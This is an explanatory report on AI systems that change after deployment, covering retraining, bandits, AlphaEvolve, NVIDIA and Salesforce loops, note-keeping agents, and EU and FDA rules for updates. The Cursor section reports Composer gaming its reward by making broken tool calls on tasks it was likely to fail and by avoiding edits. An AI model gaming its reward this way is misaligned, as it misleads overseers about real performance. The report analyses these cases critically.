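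In its research on model architectures, AgentX reuses a lesson only when it has evidence from at least two runs, and a separate agent tries to refute the proposed explanation. It also checks whether a new component works as intended. In one experiment, a new gate appeared to improve accuracy slightly, but its output stayed close to zero throughout training, so it could not have been the cause. AgentX did not record the gain. After a one-line fix, the gate worked and the improvement was about seven times as large.

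### Models that help build their successors

Anthropic describes a different kind of loop in its own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

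Claude helps to build the next Claude, which can then take over part of the research on the version after that, so the proposer can change. YouTube's loop has no such step, but it does test rival configurations on viewers and use the results to choose between them. The research that Anthropic measured does not depend on choosing between rival successors by testing them on users.

The 26% figure measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much the research has improved. The share could rise because the models become more capable, staff delegate more readily, or the mix of tasks changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that growing AI participation does not by itself demonstrate sustained recursive improvement. Chen and colleagues report that in a June 2026 essay, Anthropic still described choosing which problems matter as a bottleneck, even though Claude was by then writing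 over 80% of the company's merged code.

A direct test would be to give two versions of Claude the same starting model, budget and human help, then compare the successors they produce. This would require training at least two new models, whereas AgentX can compare two sets of instructions by replaying a few tasks.

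## Borderline systems

Some deployed systems meet only part of the definition of closed-loop search. Their classification depends on what persists after the request, whether the system compared alternatives, what scored those alternatives, and whether the score decided which one persisted. A difference in one of these facts is often enough to change the classification.

### Cursor's online training

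The code editor Cursor has two models that train on live feedback. Cursor Tab learns from programmers' responses to its suggestions, and Composer is an agent that changes code on request.

Tab's reward depends on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of

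0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

During use, the model's choices are partly random, and training makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely. The calculation for each update is valid only for data that the current weights produced, so Cursor has to release each new version before collecting data for the next update.

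The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes and people used the editor equally often, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as they had from the previous model (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). They benefited by seeing fewer suggestions they did not want. Jain does not describe the comparison as an A/B test, so other differences between the two periods may have contributed.

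Composer's cycle takes about five hours, compared with at most two for Tab. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. As in scheduled retraining, the new version then goes through a validation gate. Cursor runs it through offline tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

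Cursor also reports an A/B test of Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%. The company gives no confidence intervals, sample sizes or test length. It says it improved the model "via A/B testing", but does not make clear whether it used the test to choose between versions or only to measure a gain.

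Composer's loop, like Tab's, is frequent retraining, because it never proposes an alternative to the configuration Φ. When Φ had to change, people changed it. For example, Cursor at first discarded training examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Staff fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Staff noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

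Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users are less forgiving. But in both of these cases the reward did not capture what users wanted, and people had to correct it. More cycles with the same reward would have reinforced the behaviour.

People also redesigned the training for later versions. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

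Cursor's system would count as a self-improvement loop if software proposed several reward functions, trained a model with each, and kept the model whose edits lasted longest in users' code. Adding a live test before each release would not be enough. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system with such a test, which trains a code-completion model on users' responses and deploys the result only if it beats the original's acceptance rate in an A/B test. The test result determines which weights are kept, but both versions have the same configuration, so the system is still doing retraining, with a live test before release.

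### Contextual bandits

A contextual bandit learns from each response which option suits which kind of user, but it gets feedback only on the option it picked. Suppose Ines's video service has two pictures for the sailing documentary, one of a boat and one of the captain's face. The bandit estimates each picture's click rate separately for viewers who have recently watched films about the sea and for viewers who have not. It shows the picture with the higher estimate for that kind of viewer on 90% of requests and picks a picture at random on the other 10%.

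Ines belongs to the first group, and the random choice gives her the captain's face. She clicks on it. The bandit then updates its estimate by

new estimate = old estimate + (outcome − old estimate)/n

where the outcome is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of times it has now shown that picture to this group.

| Picture | Before Ines's request | After her click |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 48 clicks in 200 displays (24.0%) | 48 in 200 (24.0%) |
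| Captain's face | 9 clicks in 39 displays (23.1%) | 10 in 40 (25.0%) |

The picture of the captain's face now leads. If Ines's neighbour has also watched films about the sea, his chance of seeing it has risen from 5% to 95%. Viewers in the other group are unaffected.

One click is weak evidence for such a large switch, because an estimate from 40 displays has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The random displays let the bandit correct mistakes. Without them, a picture that got no clicks in its first few displays might never appear again. More sophisticated bandit algorithms also account for the uncertainty of each estimate when choosing a picture.

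Exploration loses some clicks. If the true click rates are 24% and 20%, showing the worse picture to 5% of the group lowers the average click rate by 0.2 percentage points. An A/B test that splits viewers evenly lowers it by 2 points, but only until the test ends.

Choosing a picture for Ines based on her history is personalisation, because her history is part of u and the table of estimates stays fixed while the service answers her. Updating the table is a search, because the bandit compares two options on live viewers, assigns some of those viewers at random and uses the clicks to decide what similar viewers will see next. The updated table persists and is shared across viewers, so one viewer's click can change another's page.

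This is a search over θ, however, since the bandit changes only the learned numbers. Engineers supplied both pictures, the grouping of viewers and the 10% exploration rate, and the bandit cannot alter any of them. The process would become closed-loop search over Φ if an agent used the click rates to design new pictures, added them to the list and removed those that performed worst. If the service instead kept a separate table for every viewer, all the learning would belong to u, and the whole process would be personalisation.

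The type of option also matters. If the options were two rankers with different architectures, the same update rule would be choosing between configurations, but only between the two that engineers had built.

In Jain's simplified version, Cursor Tab has the structure of a contextual bandit. The code on the screen is the context, and the options are to show a suggestion or show nothing. The full system differs because one suggestion can lead to another.

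### Tuning inside a retraining job

A retraining job can include a search, in which software compares alternatives and uses a score to choose which one to keep. Suppose the nightly run at Ines's service trains three rankers on the same logs, with learning rates of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data. It picks 0.03 on Monday and 0.01 on Tuesday.

The score comes from logged data, and each night's run tries the same three values whatever happened the night before. The job is therefore scheduled retraining with an offline search inside it. It changes the learning rate but not the procedure that chooses it. To turn this into closed-loop search by production outcomes, the service would have to give the three rankers to different groups of viewers, keep the one with the best viewing time and choose the next night's learning rates around the winner's.

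### AlphaEvolve's data-centre heuristic

AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, generates candidate programs instead of taking them from a list. Google's Gemini models write new versions of a program, and an automated evaluator runs and scores them. The programs go into a database, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which to include in later prompts. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve* how an early version of the agent improved Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres.

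A machine can run out of memory while it still has idle processors, or the reverse, and the leftover capacity is then stranded. AlphaEvolve searched for a formula that ranks the machines available for a job. The one it found is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the processing power the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and m is the same ratio for memory. Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score.

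Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. One machine has 4 cores and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 8 cores and 10 GB free, so c is 0.25, m is 0.8 and the score is about −4.6. Borg picks the first machine, leaving 2 cores and 8 GB free for other jobs. The second would have had 6 cores but only 2 GB left, a combination few jobs could use.

The agent's score came from a data-centre simulator that replayed historical records of jobs and capacity. The team then tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used. It did better than the formula in production, so Google rolled it out to every data centre. Novikov and colleagues write that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results, and that the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. According to Google DeepMind's announcement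 of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the formula had by then been in production for over a year.

This is a closed loop over Φ, because each round's results shape the next round's proposals. But it is not search by production outcomes, because the live measurement of 0.7% was made after the search had ended and only on the winning formula. It would have been search by production outcomes if Google had run competing formulas in separate data centres, measured the stranded capacity in each, and returned those measurements to the agent for its next proposals.

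The simulator was apparently a good substitute for the live system. A scheduler's jobs have known requirements, whereas viewers may react to a new ranker in ways that no log contains. The risk was also limited because the formula only orders machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

In another use of AlphaEvolve, the offline score was very close to the outcome that mattered. The agent looked for a faster way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, and each candidate's score was its running time on Google's real chips. The agent worked with half of the input sizes collected from real users, and the team tested the result on the other half. The operation became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The score didn't rely on simulated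 users or hardware, so a separate live test would have added little.

Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to customers, who write a scoring function, let the agent optimise code against it, and deploy the result. The search is guided by production outcomes only if the customer's scoring function measures them.

### NVIDIA's data flywheel

NVIDIA's internal chatbot, NVInfo, serves more than 30,000 employees. A model routes each question to one of seven specialised components, such as those for company policies or holiday calendars. The chatbot also rephrases the question before searching for documents. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a "closed-loop system" that uses employees' feedback to improve the routing and rephrasing.

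The team collected 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings and looked for the causes of the negative ones. In 26 cases (5.25%), the router had chosen the wrong component. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the holiday calendar instead of the policies. After reading 250 of the 495 cases by hand, the team estimated that rephrasing errors caused another 3.2%, which left 91.5% with other causes. In one rephrasing error, the chatbot expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services".

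A language model helped with the diagnosis but was not very reliable. It flagged 140 questions as wrongly routed, of which 32 were. Shukla and colleagues claim that the model detected routing errors with 77% accuracy, but these counts mean that 77% of its flags were false alarms. The rephrasing errors had no automated diagnosis and had to be found by manual reading, which they call a bottleneck that would not work at a larger scale.

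People then chose the fixes and compared several models offline:

| Step and model | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Routing: original model, 70 billion parameters | 96% | 0.26 s |
| Routing: 8 billion parameters, no tuning | 14% | 0.08 s |
| Routing: 8 billion parameters, tuned prompt | 86% | 0.08 s |
| Routing: 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 s |
| Rephrasing: original model, 70 billion parameters | 73.8% | 1.9 s |
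| Rephrasing: 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 77.5% | 1.1 s |

The new router was faster and cheaper but no more accurate on the test questions, even though routing errors had prompted the project. The rephrasing model gained 3.7 points on about 500 synthetic questions, which another language model wrote from four real examples. A difference of that size on so few questions could be chance. Together, the two changes cut answer time from about 12 seconds to about 11.

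There were many alternative models, and the winning ones persist for every employee. But engineers proposed them, offline tests scored them, and people decided which to use. The live ratings helped people find faults but were not used to choose between repairs, so this is manual improvement based on live evidence.

NVIDIA's system would be search by production outcomes if the company gave rival routers to random groups of employees and kept the one with fewer thumbs-down ratings. At this scale such a test would hardly work, which is a good reason to score fixes offline, as the team did. If a perfect router eliminated all routing complaints, of which there were 26 in three months, an even split of employees over the same period would be expected to produce about 248 complaints with the old router and 235 with the new one. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 22, so the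 test could not reliably detect the real improvement of 13.

### Salesforce's weekly workflow

At the software company Salesforce, an AI generator writes *skills*, which are folders of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Contributors submit each skill as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging. In *Closing the Loop*, Sechdeva describes a workflow that turns the reviewers' repeated comments into new instructions for the generator.

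The workflow runs once a week, but only if contributors have merged at least 15 relevant pull requests and no earlier proposal is still open. It then goes through these steps:

1. It collects the reviewers' comments and removes automated messages and authors' replies.
2. A language model groups similar comments and ranks each group by frequency multiplied by severity.
3. An editing agent makes at most five improvements to the generator's instructions, changing no more than 100 lines.
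4. The edited generator goes through three kinds of offline test, and any decline ends the run.
5. If it passes, the workflow submits the edit as a draft for a person to review.

One kind of test loads more than 80 other skills and checks whether a generated skill activates for ten queries that should trigger it and stays inactive for ten that should not. Another applies 21 fixed rules on matters such as names and file formats. Language models grade the text for qualities that a script cannot check.

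The workflow changes a set of written instructions, which belongs to Φ. It looks like retraining because it runs weekly, but it doesn't train anything.

The workflow changed the instructions in two of its first six cycles. The first cycle corrected gaps in the generator's core instructions, and the sixth made smaller edits to supporting files. Sechdeva interprets the four cycles without changes as a sign that the system is converging, because a better generator attracts fewer comments. That may be right, but three of the four stopped at the initial check for enough new material. A period with few pull requests would also stop a run there, even if the generator had not improved.

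Before the seventh cycle, Salesforce changed its rules for the header of each skill file, but the generator kept following the old ones. The workflow scanned 34 pull requests, found ten patterns and applied five edits, including a correction for the new rules. Sechdeva writes that no one noticed the outdated guidance, but reviewers had flagged it in five pull requests. The workflow connected their comments and corrected the guidance.

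This workflow is an automated search over Φ that takes live evidence as input and scores candidates with offline tests. Each cycle produces only one candidate, which is compared with the current instructions, and a person makes the final decision. The team also tracks a production outcome, how often the same comments recur in later weeks, but does not use it to decide whether to keep an edit. If the workflow kept edits that reduced repeated comments and reversed the others, it would be searching by production outcomes.

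### Agents that keep notes across tasks

Some agents write notes after each task and consult them on later ones. When an agent uses the same notes for every task, those notes are a shared artifact. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shared notes reliably help.

One team compared two methods on web-browsing tasks, such as finding a product or changing a setting. Agent Workflow Memory summarises reusable steps from successful tasks, skips duplicates and gives the agent all of its notes for every task. ReasoningBank also draws lessons from failures and retrieves only the notes most relevant to the current task. The team ran each experiment three times and used three benchmarks with 12 groups of tasks.

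On a group of 180 tasks, the agent's best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without notes and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across both methods and all 12 groups, the spread between runs increased in 17 of 24 cases, fell in five and stayed the same in two. Three runs give only a rough estimate of any one spread, so the overall pattern is more convincing than the individual figures. A plausible cause of the pattern is that an early chance result can enter the notes and influence every later task.

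One such accident involved travel distances. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere. This occasionally produced an acceptable answer, so the method went into the notes. The earlier it appeared there, the more often the agent later used it in place of the website's own route planner.

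The order of tasks mattered even more. On WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks, the agent without notes succeeded 54.8% of the time. In the benchmark's usual order, which tends to put easier tasks first, ReasoningBank raised this by 1.5 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. The shuffled result may be closer to ordinary use, because users do not usually send an agent their easy requests first.

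Some harmful notes recommended actions that were impossible in the test environment, such as calling a website's programming interface or asking the user for confirmation. The team gave the note-writing model the scoring criteria, error messages from the browser, and instructions to avoid such advice. These additions removed 31% of the loss under shuffled orders, but the agent still did worse than without notes.

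Neither method scores its notes and discards those that do not help. The team told the note-writing model whether each task had succeeded, and Agent Workflow Memory writes notes only after successes. But that score is for the task, which can succeed despite bad advice or fail despite good advice. Retrieving notes by relevance does not solve this either, because a relevant note can still be wrong. Ye and colleagues call such memories "unverified hypotheses" and recommend a validation step to remove the bad ones.

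These agents therefore accumulate changes without searching. They would be searching if they attempted comparable tasks with and without a new note and kept the note only if it improved the results. This would take many repetitions, because the effect of one note is hard to detect when identical runs of the same agent differ by 4.4 points.

### The cases compared

| System | What persists? | Were alternatives compared? | What scored them? | Did the score decide? | Verdict |
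|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Tab and Composer | New shared weights | No rival designs; Composer's new weights face a release check | Offline tests, for Composer's releases | Yes, for Composer's releases | Frequent retraining on live feedback |
| Contextual bandit | Shared estimates | Yes, from a fixed list | Live responses | Yes | Personalised choice with a live search over θ |
| Tuning inside a nightly run | Weights and the chosen setting | Yes, from a fixed list | Held-out logs | Yes | Retraining with an offline search inside |
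| AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula | New code | Yes, generated by software | A simulator | Yes during the search; people then deployed the winner | Closed-loop search with an offline score |
| NVIDIA's data flywheel | New models for two steps | Yes, chosen by people | Offline test questions | No, it informed people's decision | Manual improvement based on live evidence |
| Salesforce's workflow | New instructions | Yes, one edit against the current version | Offline tests | It could reject an edit; a person approved the rest | Automated search with an offline score |
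| Agents that keep notes | Notes for later tasks | No | Nothing scored individual notes | No | Accumulation without search |

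## Rules for systems that change after approval

Cursor can release new weights for its coding models several times a day because no outside body has to approve them first. Software that diagnoses patients usually needs such approval. The assessor examines one version, with weights θ₀ and configuration Φ₀, and the evidence of safety comes from tests of that version. Once the manufacturer installs new weights θ₁, doctors are using a product that nobody outside the company has assessed. Requiring a new assessment for every change would leave hospitals with outdated models, but without any reassessment the original approval would soon mean little. A rule therefore has to state which later changes the original assessment still covers.

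The European Union and the United States have similar rules for systems that change after approval. The manufacturer describes future changes, the assessor examines that description along with the product, and changes that match the description need no new assessment.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) describe an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because adaptiveness is optional, the law covers both a frozen model and one that retrains every hour, so the definition does not distinguish between retraining, personalisation and search.

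The rules on later changes apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and many AI-based medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, sets out the definition in Article 3(23). A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

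Under Article 43(4), if a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A retraining run that engineers start by hand may not fit that description. It could still avoid a new assessment, because Article 3(23) covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment.

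Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Diagnostic software can easily create such a feedback loop. Suppose 500 men and 500 women have a heart condition, and the software flags 90% of the men and 60% of the women. If only flagged patients get a confirming scan, the next training set will contain 450 confirmed cases in men and 300 in women. The model will then have less evidence about women, whose cases it already misses more often.

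The AI Act's definitions have applied since February 2025, but most of its high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the duty to reassess a modified high-risk system has little practical effect. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equal protection. Its decision could limit some of the Act's requirements for medical devices, including the one on feedback loops.

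High-risk systems on the market before these dates come under the Act only if their designs later change significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus does not specify whether new weights count as a design change. Retraining with the same Φ arguably leaves the design unchanged, while a loop that rewrites Φ would probably change it eventually.

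### Routine updates in the EU

In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification. CERRE illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that uses high-risk software to rank job applicants. Each of these changes could alter the risks:

- The retailer retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
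- Staff lower the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

Retraining changes the data D, while the other two changes affect Φ. Under the law, however, whether a change needs a new assessment does not depend on which of these it affects. A new cut-off may not need one if the original assessment covered a range of cut-offs. Retraining on familiar data may need one if it harms a group in a way nobody planned for. Providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment.

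Advance approval also works one product at a time, so it can miss risks in a chain of products. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses the estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. Suppose the third system gives patients a more sensitive alarm if their risk is above 10%. An approved update to the first system corrects an elderly patient's estimate from 12% to 9%. The new estimate is more accurate, but the patient loses the sensitive alarm even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The alarm system's maker chose the 10% threshold using the old estimates and would have to test it again.

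### Change control plans for US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, it can approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for AI-enabled devices. It recommends the same three parts as the version of December 2024, which describes them in detail:

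1. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often updates will happen. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
2. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It fixes the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps test data separate from training data.
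3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of them all.

Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

The plan must also state whether software makes each change automatically or a person takes part. FDA calls automatic changes to a model "continuous learning". It is willing to consider them but regards them as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers limit how much an automatic update can change the model.

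The plan must also state whether a change is *global*, meaning the same on every device, or *local*, meaning it differs between hospitals or patients. For a local change, it must describe the conditions that justify the change. Whether a change is global or local is independent of whether it is manual or automatic. An engineer who recalibrates a device for one hospital makes a manual local change, while a nightly run that updates every device is automatic and global.

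The requirement that planned changes be specific separates retraining from search, but neither of these distinctions does. A nightly run with a fixed procedure and an agent that rewrites the device's code would both count as continuous learning in FDA's sense if software installed the results.

If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may retest if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that meets the law. But once FDA has authorised a plan, departing from it can make the device illegal to sell, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction.

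### A diagnostic tool in three versions

A hypothetical company makes software that reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the probability that the patient has heart failure. The software recommends an ultrasound scan if the estimate is 30% or more. The company is considering three versions. The account below of how the rules apply to them is an inference from the texts, not a regulator's decision.

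**Quarterly retraining.** The company trains the same architecture on recent recordings every three months. Its plan requires the new model to detect at least 90% of cases overall. The detection rate for any age group may be at most two percentage points below that of the original model and at most two points below that of the last model. One quarter, the results are:

| Detection rate | Original model | Last quarter's model | New model |
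|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Patients over 80 | 90% | 88.5% | 87% |

The new model is the best overall, and among patients over 80 it is only 1.5 points below the last one. It still fails because it is three points below the original for that group. FDA recommends both comparisons. If the plan compared each model only with the last, the rate could fall by up to two points every quarter, or 16 points in two years, without any model failing.

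Scheduled retraining fits both sets of rules well. The company cannot know next year's weights, but it can specify in advance the data, the procedure and the limits on performance. In the EU, retraining within those limits should not count as a substantial modification.

**Adaptation to each patient.** The tool compares a new ECG with the patient's earlier ones, which it receives as user state u. The weights and configuration stay fixed, so a longer patient history is an input, not a modification. The original assessment still has to cover this function. The company would need to test the tool on patients with no earlier recordings, with one and with many, and check what happens if a recording belongs to someone else.

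The answer changes if the tool trains an adapter for each patient. Under FDA's guidance, this would be an automatic local change. The plan might allow an adapter only after five recordings and keep its estimate within five percentage points of the shared model's. No single patient has the thousands of recordings needed to test one adapter thoroughly, so the company would have to test the procedure for making adapters on a large group of patients and monitor individual results afterwards.

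In a loop that rewrites its own processing code, an AI agent proposes new code for cleaning the signal and new network designs. It tries them in different hospitals, then builds on the version that finds the most confirmed cases. In March it writes a filter that removes the slow drift caused by breathing. In April it adds the text of the referral letter as an input.

Some of the agent's changes would fit a plan, but others would not:

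| Change | Can the company specify it in advance? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New weights from the same kind of data | Yes | FDA's guidance |
| Recordings from another make of ECG machine | Yes, with suitable tests | FDA's guidance |
| A choice among five filters that engineers wrote | Probably, if the company tests all five | Inference |
| A filter that the agent has not yet written | Hardly, because its risks are unknown | Inference |
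| Detecting a different disease | No, because the intended purpose changes | FDA's guidance and the AI Act |

A search can therefore fit a plan if it chooses from a list, as Google Vizier's does, but the list has to be short because the impact assessment has to consider how changes affect each other. Five filters give five cases to test, whereas ten independent changes that can each be on or off give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

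### Where open-ended search strains the rules

A supporter of the agent's loop could propose a plan that sets fixed tests and accepts any code that passes them. This has some appeal, because patients care whether the tool works, not how its filter is written. Quarterly retraining already relies on the same idea, since its plan sets performance limits without specifying the weights.

Tests cover only the risks that their writers thought of. Experience with earlier versions is a reasonable guide to what can go wrong when the architecture and inputs stay the same, but new code can fail in new ways. For example, the March filter might also remove part of the signal in patients with pacemakers, and the test recordings might include hardly any such patients. The April change creates risks that no set of ECGs could reveal, such as the model learning to repeat the suspicion in the doctor's letter.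 FDA also asks the company to justify each specific change to a model's architecture, which it cannot do until the agent has proposed the change.

A fixed test set would also become less reliable as the agent tried more candidates on it, for the reasons Sun and colleagues' experiments showed. The company could collect fresh test data for each round, but confirming heart failure takes an ultrasound scan, so the supply of new data would limit how fast the agent could search.

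Scoring changes by production outcomes creates a more basic conflict. A change control plan requires a change to meet acceptance criteria before the company installs it, but the loop has to use the change on patients to find out whether it is acceptable.

The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, except tests in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate route for real-world tests, which the EU extended in 2026 to regulated products such as medical devices. That route covers testing before a system goes on the market, but the loop would keep testing new versions inside a product that hospitals already use. CERRE lists A/B tests inside products on the market among the practices whose legal status needs clarifying.

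The company could avoid much of this by running the agent on stored recordings, as Google did when AlphaEvolve searched for a scheduling formula in a simulator. People would then review the best-performing code and apply for approval of that one change. The company could still use changes the agent finds, but the loop would no longer run through live use, and each round would take as long as an approval.

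### Records for audit and rollback

An auditor who wants to reproduce one result, y = f(x, u; θ, Φ), needs all four ingredients as they were at the time of the request. Suppose a patient has an ECG on 3 March. The tool estimates a 24% probability of heart failure and does not recommend a scan. In June, another doctor finds that she has the disease. The company replays the March ECG:

| Patient's history | Weights | Estimate |
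|---|---|---|
| As of March | In use in March | 24% |
| As of March | Previous quarter's | 33% |
| As of June | In use in March | 36% |

The second replay shows that the previous model would have recommended a scan. That alone does not make the retraining a mistake, since the new model may have found other cases that the old one missed. The third replay uses recordings made after the missed diagnosis. A company that had kept only the latest history would get 36% and might wrongly conclude that the tool had recommended a scan in March.

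What else the company has to keep depends on how the version came about. The following list is derived from the three processes and is not a legal checklist:

| Version | Extra records for an audit | What a rollback restores |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining | The training data, the procedure and the test results of every run, including failed ones | The previous weights for all patients |
| Adaptation to each patient | The history or adapter at the time of each request, with the date and source of every entry | One patient's earlier record |
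| The agent's loop | Every candidate's code and scores, including rejected ones, and which hospitals used it | Earlier code with the weights trained for it |

The more candidates an agent tests, the more likely it is that the winner only looks better by chance. An auditor therefore needs to know about the rejected candidates, because the winning filter alone doesn't show how many were tested.

Rolling back the loop is also harder than restoring old weights. If the agent's third change turns out to be harmful and two later changes were built on it, removing only the third leaves a combination that nobody has tested. Returning to the version before the third change is safer, but it also discards the two later changes. The company must also correct the agent's record of past results, or the agent may propose the harmful change again.

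The company has to keep the original version usable even if it never expects to return to it. FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original. The agency's most common approval route requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an existing one, and a competitor using this route must also compare its device with the existing device as it was before any changes under the existing device's plan.

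Keeping patient histories for audits makes privacy harder to protect, because each stored history is another copy of the patient's data. To delete her record completely, the company would need to find and erase every copy. It could store fewer copies by keeping one dated log of entries, from which it can reconstruct the history at any earlier moment.
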